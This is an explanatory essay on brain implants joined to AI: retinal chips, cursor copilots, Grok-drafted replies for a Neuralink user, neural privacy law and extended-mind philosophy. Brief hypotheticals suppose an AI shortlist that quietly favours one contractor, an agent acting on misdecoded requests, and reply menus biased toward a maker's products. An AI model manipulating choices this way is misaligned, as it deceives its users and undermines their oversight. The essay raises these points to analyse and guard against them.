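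In October 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported better results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from a trial of the PRIMA implant. The participants had lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration, which destroys light-sensitive cells in the middle of the retina. Surgeons placed a chip 2 millimetres square under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip as near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels turn that light into electric current, which stimulates the retina's surviving cells.

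Thirty-eight people received the implant, and the researchers tested 32 of them a year later. Twenty-six could read at least two more lines of an eye chart than before, and the average gain was about five lines. Twenty-seven used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words. Nineteen people had serious side effects, such as raised pressure in the eye or bleeding under the retina, most of which cleared up within two months.

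This is a large gain for people who could no longer read, but it is far below normal sight. The chip has 378 pixels, whereas a healthy eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. The picture has no colour and covers only a small area. Without magnification, the size of the pixels limits sharpness to about 20/420, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 420 feet. Users can magnify the image to read smaller print, but then they see even less of the page at once.

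Neuralink's visual implant is at an earlier stage. It is meant to stimulate the brain's visual area directly, so in principle it could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. In September 2026 Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* still listed the human trial as "upcoming" and reported an implant in a blind cat. Until people have tried it, nobody can say how much they would see or whether it could ever surpass a healthy eye.

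Paradromics objects to Zheng and Meister's talking computer, arguing that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. Seeing the picture is also better for oversight. A person may use only 10 bits a second of what they see, but they choose which 10, whereas the software chooses what goes into a spoken description.

### Steering with a few bits

A person can control a great deal even through a slow channel. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist from whom Engelbart took the phrase "intelligence amplification", argued that solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. Machines already amplified physical power, allowing a crane driver to lift several tonnes by moving a lever with one hand. Ashby thought a machine could amplify a person's power of selection in a similar way. The person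 would supply a small amount of selection, such as a standard that a good answer must meet, and the machine would use it to sort through far more possibilities than the person could.

Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is a rate of about 10 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a person can pick one of 1,024 options in one second, or one of about a million in two. If each option is a detailed plan that a machine can carry out, a few seconds of choosing could redirect a large amount of work.

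The typist can choose that fast because they know the alphabet and what they want to write. Unfamiliar options take much longer. If a machine described 1,024 plans in 20 words each, a person would need more than two hours to listen to them all, and 20 words might not be enough to reveal what was wrong with a plan. The machine could instead ask ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the list. That would be much quicker, but the person would depend on the machine to sort the plans honestly and ask about the differences that mattered.

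Suppose a mayor asks an AI how to spend a budget surplus. The AI considers about a million plans and shows her four. Choosing one plan from a million takes about 20 bits. The AI supplied 18 of them when it drew up the shortlist, and the mayor supplies the other two. If the four plans differ in whether the money goes to hospitals, roads, schools or tax cuts, her two bits settle the question she probably cares about most. But if all four happen to favour the same contractor, she has no influence over which contractor benefits, even with a faster connection to her brain.

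She could ask for a fifth plan that the AI had rejected, or have a different system draw up its own list from the same request. Either check would take more of her time, and she would need to know enough about the city to notice that something was missing.

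## Who is acting when a brain implant is joined to an AI

When an AI turns someone's brain signals into speech or computer commands, that person may not know which part of the result the AI supplied, and the people they talk to almost certainly won't. By contrast, a mayor who picks from an AI's shortlist knows that a machine drew it up. Engineers have added AI to brain-computer interfaces in steps, and the user specifies less with each one.

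| What the software does | What the user specifies | What the machine fills in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decoder cleans up the signal | Each movement or speech sound | Which movement or sound the noisy signal most likely stands for |
| A language model corrects words | The sentence | The likeliest words where the sounds are unclear |
| A copilot guesses the goal | A rough direction | The target and the fine movements needed to reach it |
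| A chatbot drafts a reply | Notes, or a choice from a menu | The wording and sometimes the idea |
| An agent carries out a task | A request | Every step, and any detail the request left out |

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Casey Harrell's speech implant. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network called the decoder estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. A language model assembles the sounds into likely words, and when he finishes a sentence, a larger language model re-ranks the candidate sentences.

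This can turn a misread sound into a fluent but wrong sentence. For example, Harrell's screen once showed "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated "mostly correct". Of 183,060 sentences, 53% came out exactly as he intended and he corrected another 13%. He rated 26% as mostly correct and left them that way, presumably because the other person has to wait while he fixes a sentence. Harrell is still the author of what he says, and he decides how exact it needs to be.

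### Sharing control of a cursor

In shared control, a person's signals and a machine's estimate of the person's aim together determine the action. The eye-tracking pointer Harrell uses for menus is a mild version, which drifts towards the centre of any button he looks near. In stronger versions, a wheelchair or robot uses its own sensors to avoid obstacles or navigate partly by itself, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*.

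A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), built an AI "copilot" that helps to steer a cursor. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, a preprint of the study, combine the two commands like this:

cursor velocity = 0.6 × user's decoded command + 0.3 × copilot's command

Suppose the decoder reads the user's command as "right, at full speed" while the copilot pulls upwards just as hard. The cursor goes mostly right, about 27 degrees above the horizontal. If the copilot pulls left instead, the cursor still goes right, but at half the speed it would have without the pull. If the copilot pulls left and the user's brain signal is so faint that the decoder reads it as 40% of full speed, the user contributes 0.24 and the copilot 0.3, so the cursor drifts left. Even though the weights stay fixed, a user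 with a weaker signal has less control over the cursor, and weak signals are the reason for adding a copilot.

The final study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), had four participants, who wore EEG caps and had no implants. Three were able-bodied, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. He tried to move his left leg to send the cursor left, his right leg to send it right and both legs to send it up, and he kept still to send it down.

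The copilot received only the cursor's position and the decoded velocity. Twenty times a second, it estimated which of nine possible targets the user wanted and pulled the cursor that way. With its help, the able-bodied participants hit 2.3 times as many targets a minute. The paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many according to the preprint, but 3.9 times as many according to the published abstract in Lee's *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*.

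Most of the gain came at the end of each movement. The cursor first touched the target about as soon with the copilot as without it, but the median time people then spent trying to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. So the user mostly chose where to go, and the copilot brought the cursor to a stop there. That division of work is reassuring, but the copilot had the positions of all nine targets in advance, and a user who wanted to stop between two of them would have had to steer against it.

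In another task, people steered a robotic arm over a table while a camera located four blocks and four crosses. The copilot picked up any block that came within 2.54 centimetres of the gripper, and put it down when the gripper came that close to a cross. Without the copilot, people had to hover for four seconds to trigger a grasp. When participants had to move a particular block to a particular cross, the able-bodied ones succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without the copilot and 63 of 80 with it. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 without it and 10 of 32 with it.

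The copilot wasn't given the user's intended block, so someone who steered too close to a blue block on the way to a red one picked up the blue one, which counted as a failure in this test. In a longer task, people had to move all four blocks in a set order but could put a wrong block back. The paralysed man got 93% of the blocks to the right place in that task, in a median time of about six and a half minutes. The two tasks differed in other ways too, but being able to put a wrong block back must have helped.

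A more elaborate copilot could also hinder the user. In some of the man's early attempts, the researchers set the arm to factor in which way he was steering before it acted on a nearby block or cross. Twice it failed to put a block down where he wanted, delaying him by 18 seconds and 11 seconds, and once it passed over the right block and took a wrong one. He could see each mistake and steer again.

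According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a paralysed participant could not complete the four-block task without AI. The evidence seems to be that he failed the one-block version 32 times. The researchers dropped two other paralysed people after a day of testing because they could not decode their leg signals well enough, so the results apply only to people whose signals a cap can read.

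*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control, even though a highly automated system could outperform direct control by brain signals.

### Bradford Smith's replies

In November 2024, Bradford Smith, an Arizona man with ALS who cannot speak, became the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. Until then he had typed with an eye tracker that worked only indoors in dim light, according to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*. He now uses the implant to move a cursor and type, and software reads his words aloud in a copy of his old voice, so he can talk outdoors. He told Neuralink that he was thinking of travelling outside his metropolitan area for the first time in five years, ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* reports.

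In April 2025 Smith announced on X that he was typing with his brain, and invited questions. In one of his first replies, he said he was typing it "straight from my brain". Another user noticed the reply's polished phrasing and long dash, and asked whether an AI had written it. Smith didn't answer on X, but he told MIT Technology Review that he had given Grok, Musk's chatbot, some notes on his progress and asked it to turn them into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, as Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

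So Grok had drafted the sentence in which Smith said he was typing straight from his brain. The mistake hardly matters in a cheerful post, but only Smith could have caught it.

Neuralink's engineers also used chatbots to give Smith menus of replies. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the reply that suggested a bouquet of carrots, and the system spoke it in a clone of his voice. He later described the suggestion the way people usually describe someone else's joke, calling it "a creative and funny idea".

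In both cases Smith could read the words before anyone else and reject them. That makes him responsible for them, though not their author, much as a politician is responsible for a speech that an aide wrote. But a politician's audience knows about speechwriters, whereas Smith's friend heard a joke in Smith's own voice. Smith also had to choose from what the software offered or spend minutes typing something else.

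He uses the menus because typing a full answer takes him minutes, and by then the conversation has moved on. A rule that every word must be his own would shut him out of most conversations. Harrell's experience shows how much a working voice matters. Before his implant, he could manage six or seven words a minute through an interpreter or a head-controlled mouse. He has since used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours to talk with family and friends and keep a full-time job.

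People with ALS disagree about how much an AI should help them communicate. In 2022 Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, surveyed 51 of them. A librarian felt that everything she communicated had to be in her own words, while an entertainer cared more about keeping up with a fast conversation. The choice should be theirs, and it could vary with the occasion, since someone who lets an AI supply a joke may still want to write every word of a will.

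### Handing the computer to Grok

In autumn 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours in the home of a trial participant with ALS who can no longer speak or move on his own. They tested a prototype in which he thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a request, and Grok takes over the computer's operating system to carry it out, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*. He also phoned his wife, and the implant's synthetic speech went straight into the call.

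The engineers also removed the physical button he needed to start and stop the decoding. The new software detects from his brain activity when he wants to speak, as Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) explains. For someone who is losing his last movements, this could decide whether he can start a conversation at all. But pressing the button also showed that he meant to say the words that followed.

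Neuralink has tested the new features with one participant and has published no detailed figures on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliably it works with Grok. The 5.8% word error rate that Neuralink reported for one user of its speech implant gives some idea of the problem. If each word were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, about 45% of ten-word requests would contain at least one error:

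1 − 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

A wife who hears an odd word can ask her husband what he meant, but an AI agent that receives "pay Dan" instead of "pay Jan" may pay Dan without asking.

Suppose the user asks for a cheap flight to Denver and ends up with a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. If the decoder misread the date, the natural party to blame would be Neuralink. If he gave no date and Grok guessed wrong, it would be Grok's maker. If he asked for that week and then changed his mind, it would be the user himself. The airline would see the same booking from the same account in all three cases. To settle who was responsible, someone would need a record of the decoded request, what the user saw on the screen and what Grok did.

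### Feeling like the author

The user's own sense of having done something can't replace such a record. In 2015, Nathan Evans and colleagues tested this sense in people who controlled an on-screen display through a brain-computer interface. When the researchers made the display depart from the decoded command, people usually felt less in control. But when the change corrected a poorly controlled action, their sense of control could be high, and could even rise with the size of the correction. A good copilot makes such corrections, so its users may feel most in control when it is correcting their actions the most.

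Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man with tetraplegia whose implant let him move his own arm through electrical stimulation of the muscles. They reported in 2022 that his sense of being the one who acted depended on whether what he saw and felt matched the command the implant had decoded. His motor cortex activity reflected this sense, which also affected how well he could use the device. The evidence comes from one person, but it suggests that the sense is useful as well as pleasant. Designers therefore have a good reason to strengthen it, even where that makes the machine's contribution harder to notice.

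### Words the user meant to keep private

Most speech implants decode attempts to speak, which tire people with ALS. Neuralink trained Kenneth Shock, the second participant in its speech trial, to speak aloud, then to mouth words, and finally only to imagine them, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). Imagined speech is less tiring but closer to the words people say only to themselves.

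Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues examined this risk in 2025 in four people with implants in the motor cortex. The team decoded imagined sentences in real time, with up to 74% accuracy. When participants counted shapes on a screen, the decoder also picked up some of the numbers, although nobody had asked the participants to say them, even silently.

The team found two ways to reduce the problem. Brain activity differs enough between imagined and attempted speech that they could train a decoder to ignore imagined speech. For people who prefer to imagine their words, they set the decoder to start only after it detected an unusual phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. "Hey Neuralink" could work similarly, provided the user also has a reliable way to signal the end of a request.

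Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts without much cooperation and training. This limit protects a stranger in a scanner much better than someone with a speech implant, who has already spent months training a decoder. Harrell's system saves his data and uses it to train later versions. He can stop recording by switching on a "privacy mode", but he has to remember to do this before he says something private.

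### Devices that write, and companies that close

Some implants for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease can already detect a pattern of brain activity and respond with a pulse of current, without waiting for a command. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry that an AI with this power could steer someone's choices within milliseconds, before the person was aware of choosing. Their warning concerns future systems, but ordinary stimulation has already put patients in a similar difficulty.

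In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man whose brain stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic and unable to judge his own behaviour. With it off, he could think clearly but was bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They could ask him because he was competent to answer with the stimulator off. Someone whose AI shaped their judgement all the time would also need a chance to decide with it switched off.

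Users also depend on the company that makes the device. Jon Noble, a British veteran paralysed below the neck, wrote after 100 days with a Neuralink implant that he couldn't imagine life without it. Rita Leggett, an Australian, felt much the same about an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures, but surgeons removed it after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants while more than 350 people had them.

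A company that stays in business can also change what its device does. Musk controls Neuralink, X and the company that makes Grok, and Tangermann asks whether Musk could influence what Smith says. Tangermann gives no evidence that Musk has done so. But a small bias in a menu of replies would be hard for Smith to detect, and he can't switch to another company's implant without more brain surgery.

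### Confirmation, veto and the law

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to show the decoded request and wait for the user to confirm it. Suppose 45% of requests contain an error, the user notices every one, and the implant misreads the user's answer 2% of the time. Then only 0.9% of requests would go ahead with an error. Users who are asked too often may approve requests without checking them, so a designer might require confirmation only before payments, messages and deletions.

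Users also need to see the words before they can confirm them. According to Geekweek's *Pierwszy taki implant mózgowy od Elona Muska*, the implant speech of another trial participant, Terry, goes to Grok Voice without first being turned into text. If so, Terry hears any mistake at the same time as his wife.

With a veto, the agent starts a task and the user can stop it, which works for tasks that are slow or easy to undo. But if the user can say "stop" only through the implant, the command passes through the same decoder that may have misread the request. A separate channel is safer. Harrell can select on-screen buttons with his eyes, so a stop button that worked this way would still work if the speech decoder failed.

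Neither safeguard helps when the user can't tell that the machine is serving someone else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose "fiduciary AI". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Their proposal would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on AI that interprets brain signals. The duty of loyalty, for instance, would forbid the AI from offering a menu of replies that favoured the implant maker's other products.

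They would build these duties in through training and a "guardian model", and back them with legislation and oversight bodies. The legal duty looks more useful than the technical one, because a user who can't check the main model can't check its guardian either, while a court could at least order the company to hand over both models for testing. These duties are only proposed so far, and connecting a chatbot to an implant does not by itself give a company the duties of a lawyer.

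UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. It has legal force only where governments pass laws to implement it.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one.

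Several US states have added brain data to their privacy laws, including Colorado and California in 2024 and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of both the brain and the nerves in the rest of the body, but Colorado's covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. Colorado's law therefore might not apply to a company that wants to know a customer's mood but not their name. In September 2025, senators introduced the MIND Act, a federal bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission study what further protection people need.

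The state laws govern what a company may do with a recording of someone's brain, but they don't require an agent to ask before it acts on one. Neuralink's implants are still research devices without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* notes, so the rules for clinical trials apply. If Neuralink seeks approval for the link to Grok, the FDA could ask how often Grok does something the user did not request, and how often the user stops it in time.

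## Whether a machine can be part of a person's mind

A regulator who counts how often Grok does something its user did not request has to treat Grok and the user as separate. Supporters of the closest kind of merger deny that the AI and the person would be separate. Musk, for example, described the AI layer as "you". If that is right, the AI layer's decisions are human decisions, and the person remains in control even when their brain took no part in them. If it is wrong, the person has delegated those decisions to a machine wired to their brain.

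The case for merger depends on when a device counts as part of someone's mind. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly using the example of a person with memory loss who relies on a notebook to remember things.

### Otto and his notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers start with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Picturing a quarter turn takes about a second. Turning the shape on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant turns the image just as fast as the button does. They regard this as clearly a case of thinking, yet the implant and the button perform the same rotation and differ mainly in location.

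"The Extended Mind" proposes a general rule called the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook guides his actions as her memory guides hers. A critic who says Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook would also have to say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory,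 and nobody describes her that way.

Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person can look up as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can find things in it easily and automatically believes what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this.

The speed of the connection matters much less. One thought experiment involves a woman called Lucy, whose memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain. The argument is that she still believes whatever she can recall without a struggle. If so, the faster link that Musk wants would do little by itself to make a brain and a machine one mind.

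### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of confusing being connected to something with being part of it. The nerves that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely connected to the muscle but are not part of it.

Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what distinguishes thinking from other processes. They propose that thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve representations with a meaning of their own. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed how to write addresses, whereas nobody had to agree on what a state of Inga's brain means. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as thinking.

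Clark replied, in a passage quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), that it makes little sense to ask whether a neuron or a pencil is "cognitive" on its own. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, adds that the original argument relied on the parity principle, by which the notebook counts as part of the mind because it does the job of a memory, and not merely because it is connected to the mind. This answers the charge of a fallacy but leaves open whether the notebook does the same job as a memory, which Adams and Aizawa deny.

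Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is now out of date. They argued that brains can handle language and recognise faces, while phones, personal computers and DVD players can't, because brains process information differently. Computers can now do both. Adams and Aizawa could still say that a language model works on different principles from a brain, but they would have to show this from how the model works, since its abilities no longer settle the question.

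The two sides disagree less about brain implants than about notebooks. Chalmers discusses Diva, an imaginary woman who loses the ability to divide numbers after brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit connected to her brain. Adams and Aizawa accept that her thinking could extend into the circuit. Chalmers concludes that the real dispute is about things a person reaches through perception and action, such as the notebook Otto reads. He thinks the strongest objection to the extended mind is that the mind ends where perception and action begin. A direct link to the brain would avoid this objection, and Chalmers considers brain-computer interfaces more like Diva's circuit than like the notebook.

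The case for counting an implant as part of someone's mind is therefore stronger than the case for counting a notebook. But Diva's circuit does one small operation that she used to do herself, and she still decides what to divide and why. An AI that chose her investments would differ because it would make a decision for her.

Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could hold someone's beliefs, and mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him. Even if her memory served as his, her decisions were still her own. In the same way, an AI could be part of what a person knows without its choices becoming that person's choices. Supporters of merger need to show that the AI's choices would be the person's own, but the example of Otto supports only the claim about knowledge.

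### Training, updates and owners

Clark and Chalmers' conditions give a mixed verdict on an AI that a person reaches through an implant:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | AI reached through an implant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There when needed | He always carries it | Usually, unless the connection or the company fails |
| Easy to use | He turns to the page | A thought may be enough |
| Believed automatically | He trusts every entry | Only if the user has stopped checking |
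| Accepted earlier (disputed) | He accepted each entry when he wrote it | Rarely, because the AI composes most answers on the spot |

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark writes that for a device to count as part of a person's mind, the person should usually accept its information without critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people". He thought that looking things up on Google from a phone failed this test. A chatbot may pass more easily, because its user gets one fluent answer instead of a list of competing pages to compare. It would then qualify as part of the user's mind partly because its answers are harder to check.

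The disputed condition would exclude nearly everything an AI produces, because its answers come from training in which the user had no say, whereas Otto wrote his notebook himself. Without the condition, an AI could count as part of its user's mind, but no remaining requirement would connect the device's contents to the person's own past judgement.

Updates make it harder to treat an AI as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, without giving a firm answer. Suppose a man relies on an AI to judge which charities do the most good, and its maker retrains it overnight. In the morning he gives to different charities. If the AI is part of him, he has changed his mind without learning or reconsidering anything. A company chose this change, unlike the changes that happen in his brain during sleep.

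The company may have its own reasons for the change. Erler and Müller warn that a firm could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the firm or its business partners. They suggest certifying AI advisers, as some countries do with financial advisers. Certification would help customers who treat the AI as an adviser, but people who treat it as their own memory are unlikely to check whether it is certified.

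Clark and Chalmers note that if minds extend into the world, interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A company that called its AI part of its customers' minds would then need their consent to update it, much as a surgeon needs consent to operate. It would also struggle to justify cutting off someone who missed a payment. An AI company is unlikely to want those obligations, but without them somebody else could alter or remove parts of its customers' minds.

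Clark has remained hopeful. In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (*Nature Communications*, 2025), he argued that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that they now need to get better at judging when to trust the newest ones. That history is reassuring about tools that store or calculate, but less so about tools that suggest what to want or say.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the term "midtended" for cognition that lies between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend outside them. Bradford Smith's joke about the bouquet of carrots is a good example, since a chatbot supplied the idea and he chose it. The term lets us describe such cases without claiming that the person did all of the work, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for the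 result.

A coupled system might also have the machine at its centre. Clark holds that the living organism remains the core of an extended mind and, for now, its most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and describes "human-extended machine cognition", in which people would extend a machine's thinking. An AI that consulted thousands of people through their implants and combined their answers might be an example. Each person would be part of a larger mind without controlling it, so showing that a person and a machine form one mind does not show that the person is in charge.

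### Whether the person would survive

Some supporters of merger expect people eventually to replace much of the brain, or to add so much to it that the original hardly matters. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in *Artificial You* (2019) that this could end the person it was meant to improve. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Merging with AI benefits a person only if that person still exists afterwards.
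2. Many supporters believe that a person is a pattern of memories, abilities and habits of thought, which a machine could run as well as a brain.
3. A machine could copy the pattern while the original brain went on living. There would then be two people, so having the right pattern is not enough to be the same person.
4. Large enhancements also change the pattern, and nobody has a principled way to say how much change a person can survive.
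5. Someone who replaces or outgrows most of their brain may therefore cease to exist and leave behind a different being with their memories.

If a person is instead their living brain, replacing the brain kills them, and no argument about patterns is needed to show this. Schneider doesn't claim to know which theory is right, and treats the uncertainty as a reason for caution. Her argument is much weaker against a small implant that leaves the brain intact, such as Harrell's.

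One reply is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the brain gradually. They swap a single neuron for a device that does exactly the same job, then another, until none of the original neurons is left. The patient notices nothing and behaves as before. It would be strange if replacing one particular neuron made the difference between life and death.

That shows that no single step is fatal, but many steps together still can be, just as removing one grain at a time can empty a sandpit. The reply also depends on each device doing only what the neuron did. People would merge with AI to gain new abilities, so at some point the devices would have to do something different, and premise 4 would apply again.

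Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, attacked the first premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke with his memories and character. He could not be both, since they would be two people, and there would be no reason for him to be one rather than the other. Strictly, he would not survive. Yet each of them would have everything he could want from survival, and it seems absurd that two successful transplants should be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological relation between an earlier and a later person, whether or not they are the same person.

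This makes Schneider's conclusion less frightening, but it doesn't make radical merger safe, because merger could weaken the relation that Parfit cared about. He distinguished direct connections, such as remembering an experience or still holding an intention, from continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Suppose each monthly update to an AI layer preserves 98% of a person's memories, intentions and traits. Every month connects strongly to the next, so the chain never breaks. After ten years, however, only about 9% of the original connections remain:

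0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.09

Parfit thought that both kinds of relation mattered and that direct connections come in degrees. On his view, ten years of updates might leave the person who agreed to the first one with only a little of what matters in survival. A similar change happens between childhood and old age, but the machine's maker could choose how quickly updates caused it.

### Whether the person's aims would survive

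A person could survive a merger but want different things afterward. For keeping people in control, whether their values change matters more than whether they remain the same person. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that uploaded minds guarding humanity against dangerous AI would be useful even if they were different individuals from the originals or had no consciousness. They would be useless, or worse, if they no longer cared about humanity.

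Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who experimented with implants in his own body, for the idea that people joined to machines might adopt "cyborg values" distinct from ordinary human ones. Even if the implants worked as intended, someone who could share memories instantly with other users might come to see privacy as rude and people without implants as tiresome. If such people ran the institutions that oversee AI, humans would still be in charge of the machines, but those in charge might neglect the interests of people without implants.

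The survey also describes a darker possibility from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People might hand over their skills to external modules that feel nothing, until they no longer experienced anything. Those who refused the modules would be unable to compete with those who used them, so the change could spread even if most people disliked where it led. If 1% of a population adopted the modules and that group grew by 10% a year relative to everyone else, adopters would be in the majority after about 48 years.

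Bostrom's scenario is speculative and requires modules that can do everything conscious thought does, but the theory of the extended mind does not rule it out. Clark and Chalmers allowed that experience might depend only on what happens inside the head. If so, a person's extended mind could grow for decades while the conscious part of it did less and less of the thinking.

A change in a person's aims is not always a loss. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that earlier generations often held different values from later ones, and few people today would want to return to those of the twelfth century. But it is hard to decide which of a person's aims a merged system should serve. Serving the aims they had before the merger could hold a 60-year-old to what they wanted at 25, but if the system serves whatever they want now, the machine can satisfy them by changing what they want.

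Erler and Müller describe two designs for a moral adviser that deal with this differently. One would work out what follows from the values its user has stated, which makes it more likely to preserve the user's existing aims. The other would question the user, as Socrates did, and leave them to think it through. This lets the user's aims develop, but the choice of questions could also steer the user's conclusions.

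A merged person could check a change by disconnecting the machine and considering whether they still approved of the change, as the Dutch patient did when his doctors switched off his stimulator. This works only while the brain can still make the decision alone, so it would not work for someone who had replaced most of their brain or handed over most of their judgement.

### Regulating the pair

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that AI is becoming part of people's minds and argue that safety research should start from there. They think researchers cannot make AI safe by constraining it from outside, because it already shapes the people who are supposed to constrain it. A news feed, for example, selects what someone reads before they consciously consider anything. Following other researchers, they call this layer "System 0" because it comes before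 the fast intuition and slow reasoning that psychologists call Systems 1 and 2.

One proposal is "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI each limit the other. People would set goals, interpret the context and make value judgements, while the AI found patterns and explored alternatives. Designers would require the AI to justify its claims, show its uncertainty, offer several sources and prompt users to verify answers when the stakes were high.

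Gutoreva and colleagues name three ways the arrangement can fail. The first is misattribution, which they don't define but which presumably includes mistaking the AI's contribution for one's own. The second is cognitive surrender, in which a person hands over judgement without reflection, for instance by submitting an AI's report without rereading it. The third is oracle dependency, in which one fluent answer replaces a range of sources. The user feels they understand because they always have an explanation, but they can't trace where the explanation came from.

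They also cite research that separates two errors in relying on AI. Suppose an AI makes better decisions than its user in 50 cases out of 100. A user who delegates 90 cases relies on it too much. Another user delegates exactly 50 but picks them at random, so the AI is the better decision-maker in only about 25 of them. Counting only how often people use the AI would miss this second error.

The paper's strongest point is that a person can be formally in charge of a system that has already determined what they notice. Its remedy is less new than its language suggests, because justifications, uncertainty estimates and prompts to verify are ordinary aids to oversight that work whether or not the AI is part of anyone's self. Gutoreva and colleagues also argue that supervision breaks down when AI agents complete long tasks before a supervisor can recover control, but such agents would presumably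 be too fast for a human partner too.

They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that claims based mainly on chatbots may not apply to agents. One measure they suggest is how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. But a person who agrees with a good AI after careful thought would get the same score as one who has surrendered to it. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting errors in the AI's suggestions, as in the study of doctors in Pakistan.

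Two of the three failures closely resemble what supporters of merger would count as success. In Urban's account, someone whose AI layer solves a problem feels that they solved it themselves, which an outside observer would find hard to distinguish from misattribution. Clark's condition that a person should usually believe the device without scrutiny comes close to cognitive surrender. People need some distance from a machine to doubt it and so oversee it, but under Clark's condition they must trust it enough that they rarely doubt it.

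The conflict is only partial, because Clark wrote that scrutiny should not be usual, which allows occasional checks. People who trust their memories still look at an old photograph now and then. But occasional checks catch few errors. Following Clark's 2025 advice to judge more carefully when to trust AI would catch more, but by his earlier condition it would also make the AI less a part of the user's mind.

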